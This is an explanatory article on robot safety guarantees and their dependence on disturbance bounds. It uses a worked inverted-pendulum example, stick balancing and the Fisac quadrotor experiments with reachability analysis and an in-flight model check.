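# Keeping a robot safe when its sensors cannot detect every hazard

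## What a robot's safety guarantee covers, and how wind outside the model breaks it

In robotics, a safety guarantee is a mathematical proof that a robot will avoid the conditions its designers count as failure, such as a walking robot falling over or a drone hitting a wall. Engineers base the proof on a model, which consists of equations that predict how the robot moves and an assumption about how hard outside forces can push it. Either part can be wrong. A gust stronger than any the model includes can knock over a balancing robot even if the proof contains no error, and a robot without a wind sensor can't detect the gust until it starts to tip.

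A safety guarantee states the conditions under which a particular system will not suffer a specified kind of failure. In *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) reject as a misreading the complaint that researchers who seek such guarantees are chasing "absolute safety". How much a guarantee depends on its conditions is easiest to see in a machine simple enough to work out by hand.

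### A stick, a motor and a sideways wind

The machine is an inverted pendulum: a rod with a weight at the top, free to tip left or right about a pivot at the bottom, where a motor can twist it back. Alan, Molnar and colleagues (2023), in *Parameterized Barrier Functions to Guarantee Safety under Uncertainty*, put 2 kilograms on a massless rod 1 metre long and let an unknown horizontal force act on the weight. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, took over the same pendulum as a test case and wrote its motion as

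angular acceleration = 10 sin(angle) + u/2 + (F/2) cos(angle)

with the angle in radians from upright. The first term is gravity, which pulls the stick further in whichever direction it already leans. The motor's torque is u, in newton-metres, and F is the wind-like force, in newtons.

The pendulum's angle and angular speed make up its state, the numbers that describe the robot at an instant. The controller chooses the torque u, and the largest torque the motor can apply is called its control authority. F is a disturbance, meaning an influence the controller cannot choose. Hsu and colleagues also count motor wear and errors in the equations as disturbances, along with weather. Designers cannot know F in advance, so they assume a range for it, called the disturbance bound. Oh and colleagues let F range from -2 to 2 and u from -20 to 20, and they count a lean of more than 60 degrees as failure.

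A motor of 20 newton-metres can hold this stick still at any angle short of failure, even against the full wind. A weaker one shows the limits better, so suppose that the motor delivers at most U = 4. (Neither paper uses that figure or contains the calculation that follows.) For small leans, sin(angle) is nearly the angle itself and cos(angle) is nearly 1, and the equation becomes

angular acceleration = 10 × angle + (u + F)/2

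The angle alone does not settle whether the motor can still save the stick, because a stick that leans a long way may already be swinging back. The quantity that does settle it is

z = angle + angular speed/√10

To see why, work out how fast z changes. The angle changes at the angular speed, and the angular speed changes at the angular acceleration, so

rate of change of z = angular speed + [10 × angle + (u + F)/2]/√10 = √10 × [z + (u + F)/20]

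Suppose z is positive, which means the stick is going over to the right. The best the motor can do is to apply its full torque to the left, u = -U. The worst the wind can do is to blow steadily to the right at its greatest strength, which we may call W. The bracket is then z - (U - W)/20. If z is below (U - W)/20 the bracket is negative, z shrinks, and the stick comes back. If z is above it, z grows, and the larger it gets the faster it grows. The same argument holds in mirror image on the left. The motor can therefore save the pendulum from the worst wind only if

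|z| < (U - W)/20

The 20 is the torque, in newton-metres, that gravity exerts on the weight for each radian of lean. The condition compares that torque with the torque the motor has left after cancelling the wind.

With W = 1, the limit on z is 0.15. A stick that leans 0.2 radians but is swinging back at 0.3 radians per second has a z of about 0.105, so the motor can save it. A stick that leans only 0.1 radians but is moving outward at the same speed has a z of about 0.195, so the motor can't save it if the wind blows at full strength.

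The safe set consists of all the states from which the controller can avoid failure forever, whatever disturbance within the bound occurs. It leaves out some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone that has hit nothing but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. The second stick is another example.

Much of the guarantee's strength comes from the words "whatever disturbance within the bound." Researchers compute safe sets for more complicated robots by treating the problem as a game in which an imaginary opponent picks the disturbance. In the version that Oh and colleagues solve, the opponent even sees the controller's move first. Real wind has no strategy, but assuming such an opponent covers gusts, lulls and sudden reversals without a forecast or statistics. For the pendulum, the worst pattern is a constant push in the direction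 of the fall.

### How the assumption gets into the robot

A designer who wants the pendulum to do more than stay upright can put a safety filter between the motor and the program that controls it, even if that program is still learning. The filter replaces or corrects commands that would take the robot out of the safe set and passes on the rest. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on constructing such proofs, splits a filter into a monitor, a fallback and a rule for intervening. On the pendulum, the monitor would compute z and test whether the proposed torque, combined with a wind of 1 newton, could carry z past 0.15 before the next command. The fallback would be full torque against the lean. The simplest rule switches to the fallback whenever the test fails. This can make the robot jerk back and forth near the edge of the safe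 set. Filters based on control barrier functions, which limit how fast a robot may approach that edge, make smaller corrections earlier.

The arrangement is attractive because, as Hsu and colleagues show, one engineer can design an ideal filter without knowing the task, and another can write the task program without attending to safety. The proof goes step by step. If the fallback can save the robot at the start, and the filter blocks every command that would leave the fallback unable to save it, then the fallback can save it at every later moment.

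But the filter's threshold of 0.15 depends on the assumption that W = 1. A filter designed to interfere as little as possible will let the stick go anywhere up to that threshold.

### The same pendulum in a wind of 2 newtons

A pendulum standing still at a lean of 0.12 radians, just under 7 degrees, has z = 0.12. This state is certified safe under the bound of 1 newton on the wind. If the wind really is 1 newton, the motor brings z back to zero in about half a second.

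Now let the wind be 2 newtons. The true limit is (4 - 2)/20, or 0.10, and the pendulum is already beyond it. Suppose that the motor applies its full torque from the first instant. With the wind steady, the equation for z has the solution

z = 0.10 + 0.02 e^(3.16t)

where t is the time in seconds. From 0.12 at the start, z reaches 0.20 after half a second and 0.57 after one second. The small-angle equation is getting rough by then, but the original equation leads to the same end: at a lean of 0.12 radians the full torque and the 2-newton wind leave the stick accelerating outward, and the acceleration increases with the lean. It falls. No cleverer command would have helped, since the motor was at its limit throughout, and the readings of angle and speed could have been perfect.

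The proof was valid, but it assumed a wind force of at most 1 newton, and this wind was stronger. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) provoked a failure of this kind by switching on a fan under a flying quadrotor. Their paper, *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, describes the fundamental limitation of all model-based safety analysis as "the contingency of all guarantees upon the validity of the model". Using machine learning in the controller does not remove this limitation. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021), a review of learning methods for robot control, traces any guarantee to the assumptions and structure that the designers wrote into the problem.

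A false wind bound does not always lead to a fall. At z = 0.05 the motor easily saves the pendulum from the 2-newton wind, even though the proof no longer covers that case. At z = 0.12 it would also save it if the wind blew against the lean. The proof's conclusion is wrong only between 0.10 and 0.15, a third of the certified range, where the motor cannot guarantee recovery. Fisac and colleagues make a similar general point, that the bound must be correct at least at a critical set of states, which leaves room for it to be wrong elsewhere. An uneventful record is therefore weak evidence for the bound. A pendulum that stays close to upright for months in 2-newton winds will give its owners no reason to doubt the 1-newton figure.

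Motor wear can also break the guarantee. If it reduces the motor's greatest torque from 4 newton-metres to 3 while the wind stays within its bound, the limit is (3 - 1)/20, again 0.10, and the pendulum at 0.12 falls in the same way. Other uncertainties cannot be represented in F at all. Wang and colleagues list real-world uncertainties that remain open problems for safety proofs, including noisy measurements, states the robot can observe only in part, and delays in sensing, communication and control. All of these, like the wind of 2 newtons, are unmodelled disturbances if the analysis did not allow for them.

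### What a wider bound costs

If the analysis had assumed a wind of 2 newtons, it would have left z = 0.12 out of the safe set, and a filter built on it would have stepped in earlier. The same reasoning would justify assuming 3 newtons, or 4, because a wind stronger than the one assumed could still break the guarantee.

| Strongest wind assumed, W (newtons) | Limit on z (radians) | The same limit as a standing lean |
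|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 11.5° |
| 1 | 0.15 | 8.6° |
| 2 | 0.10 | 5.7° |
| 3 | 0.05 | 2.9° |
| 4 | nothing certified | nothing certified |

Each newton added to W removes a quarter of the range that the motor could manage in still air. At W = U the wind could cancel the motor's full force, so the analysis certifies no state, not even a stick standing perfectly upright. The pendulum might still balance for years in a room without drafts, but the analysis could not prove that it would.

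The guarantee becomes a nuisance well before that point. A filter designed for 3 newtons of wind force intervenes as soon as a standing stick leans 3 degrees, which rules out any task that needs a larger lean. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp when they could not secure a safe merge onto a moderately busy highway. They also point out that a model in which the disturbance alone determines the next state would fit any record of a robot's behaviour, but would be useless because it rules out no disaster. Advice to "assume the worst" therefore has no natural stopping point short of a robot that does nothing.

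Fisac and colleagues describe the choice of bound as a difficult trade-off. Cautious bounds shrink the safe set and restrict what the robot may do, while bounds that are too tight may leave the real robot without the guarantee. Alan and colleagues saw both effects in simulations of their pendulum. A controller that assumed half the true bound left the safe set, while one that assumed double stayed inside but used a smaller part of it. A stronger motor would make the choice easier by raising U, but it would weigh more, cost more and use more power.

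Designers can avoid picking a worst wind by working with probabilities. Hsu and colleagues describe a guarantee that the chance of ever failing stays below some small number, given an assumed distribution of disturbances. They think this is reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner, where an occasional bump may be acceptable, but much less so for cars, where the dangerous events are rare because they are extreme, and a statistical assessment can miss them. This kind of guarantee allows some failures even when every assumption holds. If strong gusts are more common on a particular rooftop than in the assumed distribution, the stated probability of failure is wrong, much as the 1-newton bound was wrong.

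### From newtons to places and weather

A guarantee's modelled envelope is the set of conditions under which it is claimed to hold. For the pendulum, these are a wind force of at most 1 newton, a motor that actually delivers 4 newton-metres, a 2-kilogram weight, small leans and no delay. Only the wind limit is a disturbance bound in the ordinary sense, but the proof depends just as much on the other conditions.

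An owner cannot check most of these by looking. Instead, the owner is given an operating domain, which is the set of places, weather and tasks in which the robot is permitted to work, such as "indoors, with the windows shut". Somebody has to match this domain to the modelled envelope, and I would not expect the match to be exact. If a visitor switches on a strong fan in a closed room, the pendulum is still inside its operating domain but may be well outside its modelled envelope. *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (2023) includes a discussion of systems that have behaved unexpectedly inside their permitted conditions, and of how systems can leave those conditions because of unpredicted events or faults. It concludes that designers must assess what a system will do during such a breach. That seems right, but a guarantee like the pendulum's does not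 help with this assessment, because it covers nothing beyond the envelope.

According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning and control, a working filter needs up-to-date estimates of the state with justified bounds on their uncertainty, corrective actions that the robot can carry out, and a fallback for when the calculation fails. The pendulum's filter had perfect estimates of angle and speed but no justified bound on the wind. As a result, by the time the robot needed to correct its lean, full torque in the opposite direction was no longer enough to prevent the fall.

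### Ways of responding

Most of the ways designers respond follow from the condition |z| < (U - W)/20. The traditional response is to assume a larger bound W and accept the smaller safe set. Brunke and colleagues call this family of methods robust control, in which the designer fixes the range of disturbances in advance and does not change the controller afterwards.

Another approach is to estimate the disturbance while the robot runs, from its effect on the motion. This can make the safe range much wider. Against a wind of 2 newtons that may blow either way, the pendulum's safe range runs from -0.10 to 0.10. With an exact estimate of a steady 2-newton wind to the right, the range runs from -0.30 to 0.10, which is as wide as in still air but shifted towards the side the wind comes from. The estimate must be accurate, though, and the wind must not change faster than the estimate can follow.

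A robot can also check its model while running, without identifying what has changed. When the pendulum stands at 0.12 radians with full torque applied, a model that allows for at most 1 newton of wind predicts that the stick will accelerate inward at 0.3 radians per second squared or more. In a 2-newton wind, it accelerates outward at 0.2. By comparing the predicted and measured accelerations, a program can detect that the model's assumption is false without a wind sensor. At 0.12 radians this happens too late to save the stick, but at 0.08 the motor could still respond, so the check is most useful to a robot that keeps some distance from the edge of its safe set.

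When a robot's equations are too complicated for this approach, as with walking machines, designers often train a controller in simulation on a wide variety of pushes, loads and surfaces. This method doesn't require a single disturbance bound W, and it usually comes without a proof. The range of training conditions takes the place of the bound. Wang and colleagues warn that proofs learned in simulation can also become unreliable when real conditions differ from those in training.

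The remaining response is to leave the robot unchanged and restrict where it operates. Keeping the pendulum indoors is meant to ensure that W = 1 holds. This doesn't reduce control authority or shrink the safe set, but the robot can no longer work outside, and the guarantee now depends on somebody noticing indoor sources of wind, such as the fan.

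## Balancing a stick: which surprises better sensing would remove

Keeping the pendulum indoors works only if somebody notices the fan, so an obvious alternative is to give the robot a wind sensor. The sensor helps only if its warning comes early enough for the motor to respond, and an unstable machine leaves very little time. People face the same problem when they balance a stick on the palm of a hand, partly because of where they look and partly because they react slowly.

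### A stick on the palm of a hand

Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, model the hand and arm as a cart that slides left and right, with the stick hinged on top. The brain is the controller and pushes the cart. The eyes measure the horizontal position of one point on the stick, with a small error, and each correction takes effect after a delay of T seconds. Real balancing happens in three dimensions, and Leong and Doyle call their version "grossly oversimplified", but it allows them to calculate how hard the task is. The answer depends on T and on two rates:

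p = √((M + m)g / (M l)) and q = √(g / (l − h))

Here M is the mass of the cart, m the mass of the stick, g the acceleration due to gravity, l the stick's effective length and h the height of the point the person watches.

A small uncorrected lean grows in proportion to e^(pt), so p is the rate at which the stick falls. A shorter stick has a larger p, which is why a pencil is harder to balance than a broom. The other rate, q, matters only when the person watches a point below l. The stick can then tip about that point, which stays still while the hand slides out from under the stick. This hidden tilt grows at the rate q. As the person looks lower on the stick, q falls towards p and the watched point gives less useful information about the fall.

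Leong and Doyle prove that errors in what the eyes measure come back as larger swings of the watched point. At the worst frequency of swaying,

amplification ≥ e^(pT) × (q + p)/(q − p)

If the person watches a point at l or higher, the second factor disappears and only e^(pT) remains.

The exponential factor comes from the stick's fall. To keep the stick up, the loop of eye, brain and hand must respond in full to a lean that grows as e^(pt). By the time a correction takes effect, the lean has grown by a factor of e^(pT) since the eyes measured it, and the rest of the loop must compensate for that growth. A theorem about complex functions then shows that a loop with any linear controller must amplify measurement errors by at least that factor at some frequency. A controller that suppresses errors at some frequencies amplifies them more at others, which engineers call the waterbed effect.

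Leong and Doyle plot their results for an arm of 3.25 kilograms and a stick of 0.1 kilograms. With l = 1 metre, p is 3.18 per second, and watching a point half a metre up makes q equal to 4.43. The formula then gives these minimum amplifications:

| Delay (seconds) | Watching a point 1 metre up or higher | Watching a point 0.5 metres up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.9 | 11.5 |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 15.8 |
| 0.5 | 4.9 | 29.9 |

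Leong and Doyle consider a 0.3-second delay typical for a person and think 0.2 seconds is probably too fast to be realistic. At every delay, looking too low multiplies the minimum by 6.1, or by 5.8 if the stick weighs nothing.

The length l is two thirds of the length of a real stick, because a real stick's weight is spread along its whole length and it behaves like a weightless rod with a mass two thirds of the way up. When l is 1 metre, the stick is 1.5 metres long, and the low point in the table is only a third of the way up it. Watching the true midpoint of a light stick multiplies the minimum by about 3.

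### Looking higher and reacting faster

Anyone with an extendable pointer can try the demonstrations that Leong and Doyle describe. A short pointer is harder to balance than a long one. Balancing is also harder when looking at a low point than at the tip, at least if the person wears a cap that hides the rest of the stick from peripheral vision. A long stick watched low down is harder to balance than a shorter stick watched at its tip. The formula is consistent with this last comparison. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the minimum is 3.9 for a stick with l = 0.5 metres watched at the tip, compared with 15.8 for the longer stick watched half a metre up.

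Leong and Doyle publish no measurements of sway or of how long anyone kept a stick up, so these demonstrations support the order of difficulty but not the numbers. The formula gives only a lower limit, so a real person may do much worse.

Raising the gaze removes the factor of 6.1 and leaves e^(pT). Faster sensing would reduce this remaining factor, because T includes the sensor's delay. Leong and Doyle illustrate the effect of this delay with another test. If you hold your head still and shake a hand in front of your eyes, the hand blurs more than if you hold it still and shake your head at the same rate. The eye muscles move the eyes in both cases, but tracking a moving hand depends on slow visual processing, while a fast reflex compensates for head movements. Leong and Doyle conclude that vision limits stick balancing more than the muscles do.

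A robot can use sensors that are faster than human vision. If its total delay were 0.02 seconds, e^(pT) for the same stick would be only 1.07. No sensor can reduce this factor to exactly 1, because computing a command and building up motor torque also take time.

### How long the pendulum can wait

The formula for the stick leaves out muscle strength and assumes that the hand can push as hard as it needs to. Leong and Doyle note that, under this assumption, a 20-kilogram gym bar should be no harder to balance than a light stick, although the bar is exhausting to hold. Strength is the main difficulty for the pendulum in the wind, because its readings are perfect but its motor delivers at most 4 newton-metres.

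The pendulum's condition comes down to the number z, which combines its lean and its angular speed. In a steady wind of 2 newtons to the right, the motor can save it only while z is below (4 − 2)/20, or 0.10. Suppose that this wind starts while the motor is idle. The equation for z becomes

rate of change of z = √10 × (z + 0.1)

so z + 0.1 grows in proportion to e^(3.16t). The stick is lost when z reaches 0.10, which is when z + 0.1 reaches 0.2.

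If the stick is upright and still when the wind starts, z + 0.1 begins at 0.1 and has to double, which takes ln 2/3.16, or 0.22 seconds. If the stick is already leaning into the wind by less than 3 degrees, with z = −0.05, then z + 0.1 begins at 0.05 and has to quadruple, which doubles the time available to ln 4/3.16, or 0.44 seconds.

The doubling depends on the motor going idle at the moment the wind arrives. In still air the motor must apply 1 newton-metre to keep a stick at z = −0.05 from falling to the left, and this torque pushes the same way as the coming wind. A robot that has not yet detected the wind will keep applying the torque. The equation then contains z + 0.15 instead of z + 0.1, and the time shrinks to ln 2.5/3.16, or 0.29 seconds. If the robot has guessed the wind's direction wrong, the lean does harm.

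| When a 2-newton wind starts | Time until the motor can't save the stick |
|---|---|
| Upright, motor idle | 0.22 s |
| Leaning into the wind, motor goes idle as the wind arrives | 0.44 s |
| Leaning into the wind, motor still holding the lean | 0.29 s |
| Leaning away from the wind, motor still holding the lean | 0.13 s |

The same calculation works for other winds. After a delay of T seconds, a wind of F newtons has moved an upright stick to z = (F/20)(e^(pT) − 1), where p is now √10. The motor can still save it if this is less than (U − F)/20, where U is the motor's greatest torque. The condition simplifies to

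F < U e^(−pT)

The maximum wind that the motor can withstand therefore shrinks by the same factor that amplifies measurement errors when a stick is balanced on the palm of a hand. With no delay, the motor could keep the pendulum balanced in any steady wind below 4 newtons. With a delay of 0.1 seconds the limit is 2.9 newtons, with 0.2 seconds it is 2.1, and with 0.3 seconds it is 1.5. A designer who can't shorten the delay can fit a stronger motor, but each extra tenth of a second of delay requires 37% more torque to withstand the same wind.

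### What a sensor upwind would buy

Suppose the pendulum reacts in 0.3 seconds and has a wind sensor 2 metres upwind. A gust travelling at 5 metres per second reaches the sensor 0.4 seconds before it reaches the stick, so the motor can start to push back as the gust arrives, and the stick hardly moves. The largest wind force the pendulum can withstand rises from 1.5 newtons to nearly 4.

An even earlier warning lets the robot survive winds stronger than its motor. Full torque takes 0.07 seconds to bring z from 0 to −0.05 in still air. From there, gravity helps resist the wind, and the stick can withstand almost 5 newtons. When the analysis assumed that wind could come from either side without notice, it certified no state once the wind was as strong as the motor.

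Most of the benefit comes from the first few hundredths of a second of warning. A gust of 2 newtons leaves the motor 0.22 seconds to respond, so a robot that needs 0.3 seconds is 0.08 seconds short. If the gust travels at 5 metres per second, a sensor 40 centimetres upwind would make up the difference, assuming the gust doesn't change on the way. The owner would need a sensor on each side the wind might come from. The sensors would give no warning of a gust that forms between them and the stick, or of a passer-by who bumps into the stick.

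For this robot, the gust that passes the sensor's position is a sensing gap, a hazard that available technology could measure in time but the robot does not. The bump is close to truly unpredictable, meaning that no practical sensor could reveal its timing or size early enough to act on. A camera might detect somebody walking towards the pendulum, but it could not show that the person was about to stumble. Whether a hazard is a sensing gap or truly unpredictable depends on the robot as well as the hazard. A pendulum that reacts in 0.1 seconds can stay balanced through the 2-newton gust without any warning, while one that reacts in 2 seconds would need a sensor about 9 metres away.

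### Lack of knowledge and chance

Philosophers and engineers use an older distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, and aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance. Fox and Ulkumen (2011) illustrate the difference with the American raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. The planners did not know whether he was inside, although that was already a fact. The raid's success depended more on chance.

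Whether an uncertainty is epistemic or aleatory depends on the model, so these older categories do not correspond directly to sensing gaps and true unpredictability. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller sees none. A gust is aleatory in a model that treats the wind at the pendulum as a series of random pushes. Once the model includes the wind speed 2 metres away, much of the uncertainty about the same gust becomes epistemic. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in machine learning, likewise points out that measuring additional features can reduce uncertainty that people regard as irreducible.

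Earthquake forecasters ran into this problem. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a panel's critique of a method for assessing earthquake hazards, compares two models of the same region. One treats earthquakes as random events, and the other represents individual faults whose number and position nobody knows. Both give about the same average hazard, but the second has far more epistemic uncertainty. The panel concludes that the classification is ambiguous unless one accepts that all uncertainty is epistemic.

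Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, agree that a die roll is random only relative to a model that leaves out the details of the throw. In standard quantum mechanics, however, the moment an atom decays is random by physical law, and no richer model would predict it. That exception hardly matters for gusts and shoves. Their irreducibility is more a matter of practicality than of principle, as Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson (2012) observe in *Robustness of RISMC Insights under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications*.

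The distinction between aleatory uncertainty and uncertainty that observation can remove is useful to a robot's designer, even if the line between them can move. The National Academies panel points out that a rational person should bet the same way on a coin before the toss, when the uncertainty is aleatory, and after it, when the coin has landed but nobody has seen it. This is right for a bet, but a designer can also buy a sensor, and looking at the coin reveals the result only once it has landed. A gust 2 metres upwind is like the landed coin because it already exists and a sensor could detect it.

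The classification can also change an analysis's recommendations. Unwin and colleagues took a model of the pressure at which cracked welds in a nuclear plant would burst, and varied which of its uncertain inputs they labelled epistemic and which aleatory. They concluded from this limited test that findings that separate the two kinds of uncertainty are generally unlikely to hold when the inputs are relabelled.

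Another reason for care, given by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, is that epistemic uncertainty can link events that look independent. Suppose each of two pendulums has a 1% chance of falling this month. If the risk comes from independent random gusts on separate rooftops, the chance that both fall is 1 in 10,000. If the 1% instead comes from doubt about a wind bound that both designs share, and a wrong bound would bring both down, the chance that both fall is 1 in 100, and a second robot is no use as a backup.

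### Four kinds of hazard

A robot's designer will find it more useful to sort hazards by what anyone could do about them. Some hazards are measurable, but the robot does not measure them. The gust upwind is one, and the cables that some drones miss may be another. The remedy is to add a sensor or move an existing one to a better position, much as a person balancing a stick can watch its tip instead of its middle.

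The robot can detect other hazards only through their effects. A worn motor may have no sensor that measures its strength, but the stick responds less than it should to each command. If the wear develops over weeks, the robot has plenty of time to detect it. A sudden wind is harder to handle this way, because the robot can't infer anything until the stick starts to move, and by then some of the 0.22 seconds has passed.

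Other hazards have known statistics, but nobody can predict their timing. A designer may know that strong gusts hit a rooftop ten times a day, mostly from the west, but not when the next will come. These statistics help the designer choose a motor and a disturbance bound, and they might justify a permanent slight lean to the west. The lean is a gamble, because it leaves less time to respond when a gust comes from the east. The statistics can also be wrong. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, stress that these two kinds of uncertainty often occur together. In their example of wind loads on a building, they treat the wind itself as aleatory, while any model of its long-term statistics is epistemic and improves with more data.

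The remaining hazards are not in the model at all. Suppose the pendulum measures its angle relative to the table it stands on, and somebody props up one leg of the table. A tilt of 3 degrees affects the controller in the same way as a steady wind force of about 1 newton. A cheap tilt sensor would detect this at once, so it is technically a sensing gap, but nobody fits a sensor for a hazard they haven't thought of.

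In *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, Fauriat (2026) argues that hazards of this kind cause most of the failures that matter, and that whatever an analysis leaves out does not widen its error bars. For example, financial models before 2008 entirely omitted the possibility of mortgages failing together across many regions, rather than giving it a low probability. The article is a review with no count of failures to support the word "most", and Fauriat discloses that a language model generated its prose. The point about error bars does not depend on such a count, because analysts always calculate error bars within a model.

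Fauriat also argues that a system cannot check its own assumptions from the inside. This is only partly true for a robot. If the table tilted, the pendulum's check on its predicted acceleration would detect a mismatch even if no designer had considered tilting tables, but only after the tilt had begun to affect the stick.

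## A quadrotor above a fan: checking the guarantee during flight

The pendulum's controller could have tested its model by comparing predicted and measured acceleration. Fisac and colleagues built a similar check for a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, and tested it by turning on a fan that the safety analysis did not account for. The quadrotor backed away from the moving air when the check was running and hit the ground repeatedly when it was not. The check needs two other components: an analysis that gives every state a safety score, and a disturbance bound that a program can revise from flight data.

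### A game against the disturbance

The quadrotor's model has only two state variables, height and vertical speed, because a separate onboard controller keeps the vehicle level and stops it drifting sideways. The upward acceleration is the motors' thrust minus gravity, plus a disturbance that stands for everything the model leaves out. Fisac and colleagues measured how thrust depends on the motor command by putting the vehicle on a scale and recording how far the reading fell. The vehicle fails if it touches the floor or the ceiling, which is 2.8 metres up.

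The next step is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, which treats safety as a game between the controller and the disturbance. A flight's score is the vehicle's smallest distance from the floor or ceiling during the flight. The controller maximizes this score, and the disturbance minimizes it. The value function, V, gives the score from each starting state if both play optimally. The safe set is the set of states where V is zero or more.

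For a vehicle falling towards the floor, V has a simple formula. Let h be its height, v its downward speed, A its net upward acceleration at full thrust and W the largest disturbance. The controller's best move is full thrust, and the disturbance's best move is a steady downward push. The vehicle then slows down at a rate of A − W, so

V = h − v²/(2(A − W))

Suppose, for illustration, that A is 5 m/s². A vehicle 0.7 metres up and falling at 2 metres per second needs 0.57 metres to stop if W is 1.5 m/s², so V is 0.13 metres. If the real push is 3 m/s², the vehicle needs 1 metre to stop, so it hits the floor.

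Most robots have no such formula, so a computer stores V on a grid of states. It first sets V at each state to the present distance from failure. At every grid point, it then finds the command that does best against the worst disturbance, and it lowers V if even that command leads to a state with a lower V. It repeats this until the values stop changing. The best commands form the safe policy, which is the robot's fallback.

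The main difficulty is the size of the grid, as Bansal, Chen and colleagues explain in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), a tutorial on the method. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion.

V is also useful inside the safe set. Suppose the disturbance bound is wrong near the floor but correct at every state where V is exactly 0.4 metres. Fisac and colleagues prove that a vehicle with a higher V can then keep V at or above 0.4 metres forever, provided the safe policy takes over when V falls to that level. Every state with V at or above 0.4 metres is at least 0.4 metres above the floor, so this part of the guarantee still holds if a fan breaks the bound only below that height.

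### Turning flight data into a bound

Fisac and colleagues began with a cautious guess for the bound that was the same at every height and speed. To replace it with a measured bound, they used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the disturbance at every state and the uncertainty of each estimate. The data come from the vehicle's motion. If the dynamics model predicts an upward acceleration of 0.5 m/s² and the vehicle accelerates downward at 0.7 m/s², the disturbance at that state is −1.2 m/s².

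The Gaussian process assumes that similar states have similar disturbances. For two states that differ only in height, the correlation is

correlation = e^(−distance²/(2 × length²))

where the program fits the length to the data. If the length is 0.3 metres, disturbances at heights 0.3 metres apart have a correlation of 0.61, and at 0.9 metres apart the correlation is only 0.01. The estimate is therefore precise near states the vehicle has visited and vague elsewhere. At each state, the new bound runs from 1.96 standard deviations below the estimate to 1.96 above it, a range that contains the disturbance with a probability of 95% if the statistical model is right.

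The 95% applies to each state separately. If the disturbances at 14 states were independent, the chance that the bound held at all of them would be 49%. Disturbances at neighbouring states are correlated, so the real figure is higher, but the chance that the bound holds throughout the safe set is still below 95%.

### The check, step by step

Many safety proofs assume a bound on disturbances without providing a way to check it. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026), for example, researchers kicked and dragged a walking robot and laid slippery plastic film in its path. The robot coped, but the guarantee applies only if the disturbances stayed within the bound used in the calculation. The quadrotor's check tests this condition during flight.

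The program measures the disturbance and adds the reading to the Gaussian process, which updates the disturbance estimate at the vehicle's current state. It then recomputes the probability that the true disturbance lies within the bound the safe set depends on. If this probability is above a threshold and V is positive, the normal controller stays in control. Otherwise the safe policy takes over and steers towards states with a higher V. The normal controller resumes when both conditions hold again.

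Suppose that new readings shift the estimate by k standard deviations and leave its spread unchanged. The probability becomes

Φ(1.96 − k) − Φ(−1.96 − k)

where Φ(a) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below a. For a bound of 2 m/s² in either direction, one standard deviation is 1.02 m/s², which gives these values:

| Shift (standard deviations) | New estimate (m/s²) | Probability that the bound holds |
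|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 0.15 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the safe policy takes over when the estimate reaches about 1.1 m/s², well inside the bound, so the check can act before the assumption becomes false. A threshold closer to 0.95 gives earlier warnings but also interrupts the robot for small deviations.

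Fisac and colleagues would have preferred to compute the probability that the bound holds across a whole level of V, because the theorem's guarantee would then be permanent. The numerical methods available to them could handle only about 25 states at once, which made a useful estimate difficult, so they used the local version in flight. It guarantees, with at least the computed probability, that the safe policy will keep V from falling at the current state, but it does not cover the states the vehicle reaches next.

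To make prototyping easier, Fisac and colleagues kept the spread of the estimate fixed between updates of the bound, so the check can also miss disturbances that quickly change direction. Suppose turbulent air at one height pushes the vehicle up and down in quick alternation at 4 m/s². The readings average to zero, so the computed probability stays near 0.95 even though every reading is outside the bound of 2 m/s². A bound that responds to the size of recent errors would avoid this. In *Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation* (2026), a robot arm used such a bound, set to contain 90% of the errors in its disturbance estimate. The bound adjusted as the disturbance became more or less variable, while a fixed bound from earlier data did not.

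### Three experiments

The first experiment tested only the safe set and the safe policy, with a fixed bound of 1.5 m/s² and no check. The quadrotor started in mid-air under a learning controller whose settings were all zero, so it immediately fell. At the edge of the safe set, the safe policy commanded full thrust, and the quadrotor came to hover just above the floor. It never crashed during the experiment, but the safe policy kept intervening for a while, which slowed learning because the learning controller could not observe the results of its own commands. The quadrotor managed to climb after about 40 seconds, and after about 60 seconds it was roughly following its target, which alternated between heights of 0.1 and 1.5 metres.

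In the second experiment, a program updated the bound and the safe set during flight, starting from the same bound of 1.5 m/s². It computed a new bound from the first 10 seconds of data and a new safe set about 2 seconds later. This safe set was too permissive. The vehicle measured disturbances near the edge of the new bound, the probability fell, and the safe policy intervened several times to keep the vehicle away from the ground. An update based on 20 seconds of data produced a safe set between the first two in size, and the safe policy did not need to intervene again. The vehicle stayed inside the final safe set for the whole flight, including the time before the program had computed it.

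Ten seconds of data had therefore replaced a cautious guess with a bound that was too narrow, and the vehicle depended on the check until more data arrived. *Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes* (2026) reports a similar problem with a small robot car. A bound estimated from a single run was over-optimistic and did not hold for other runs, so the researchers had to pool three runs, about 26 seconds of driving.

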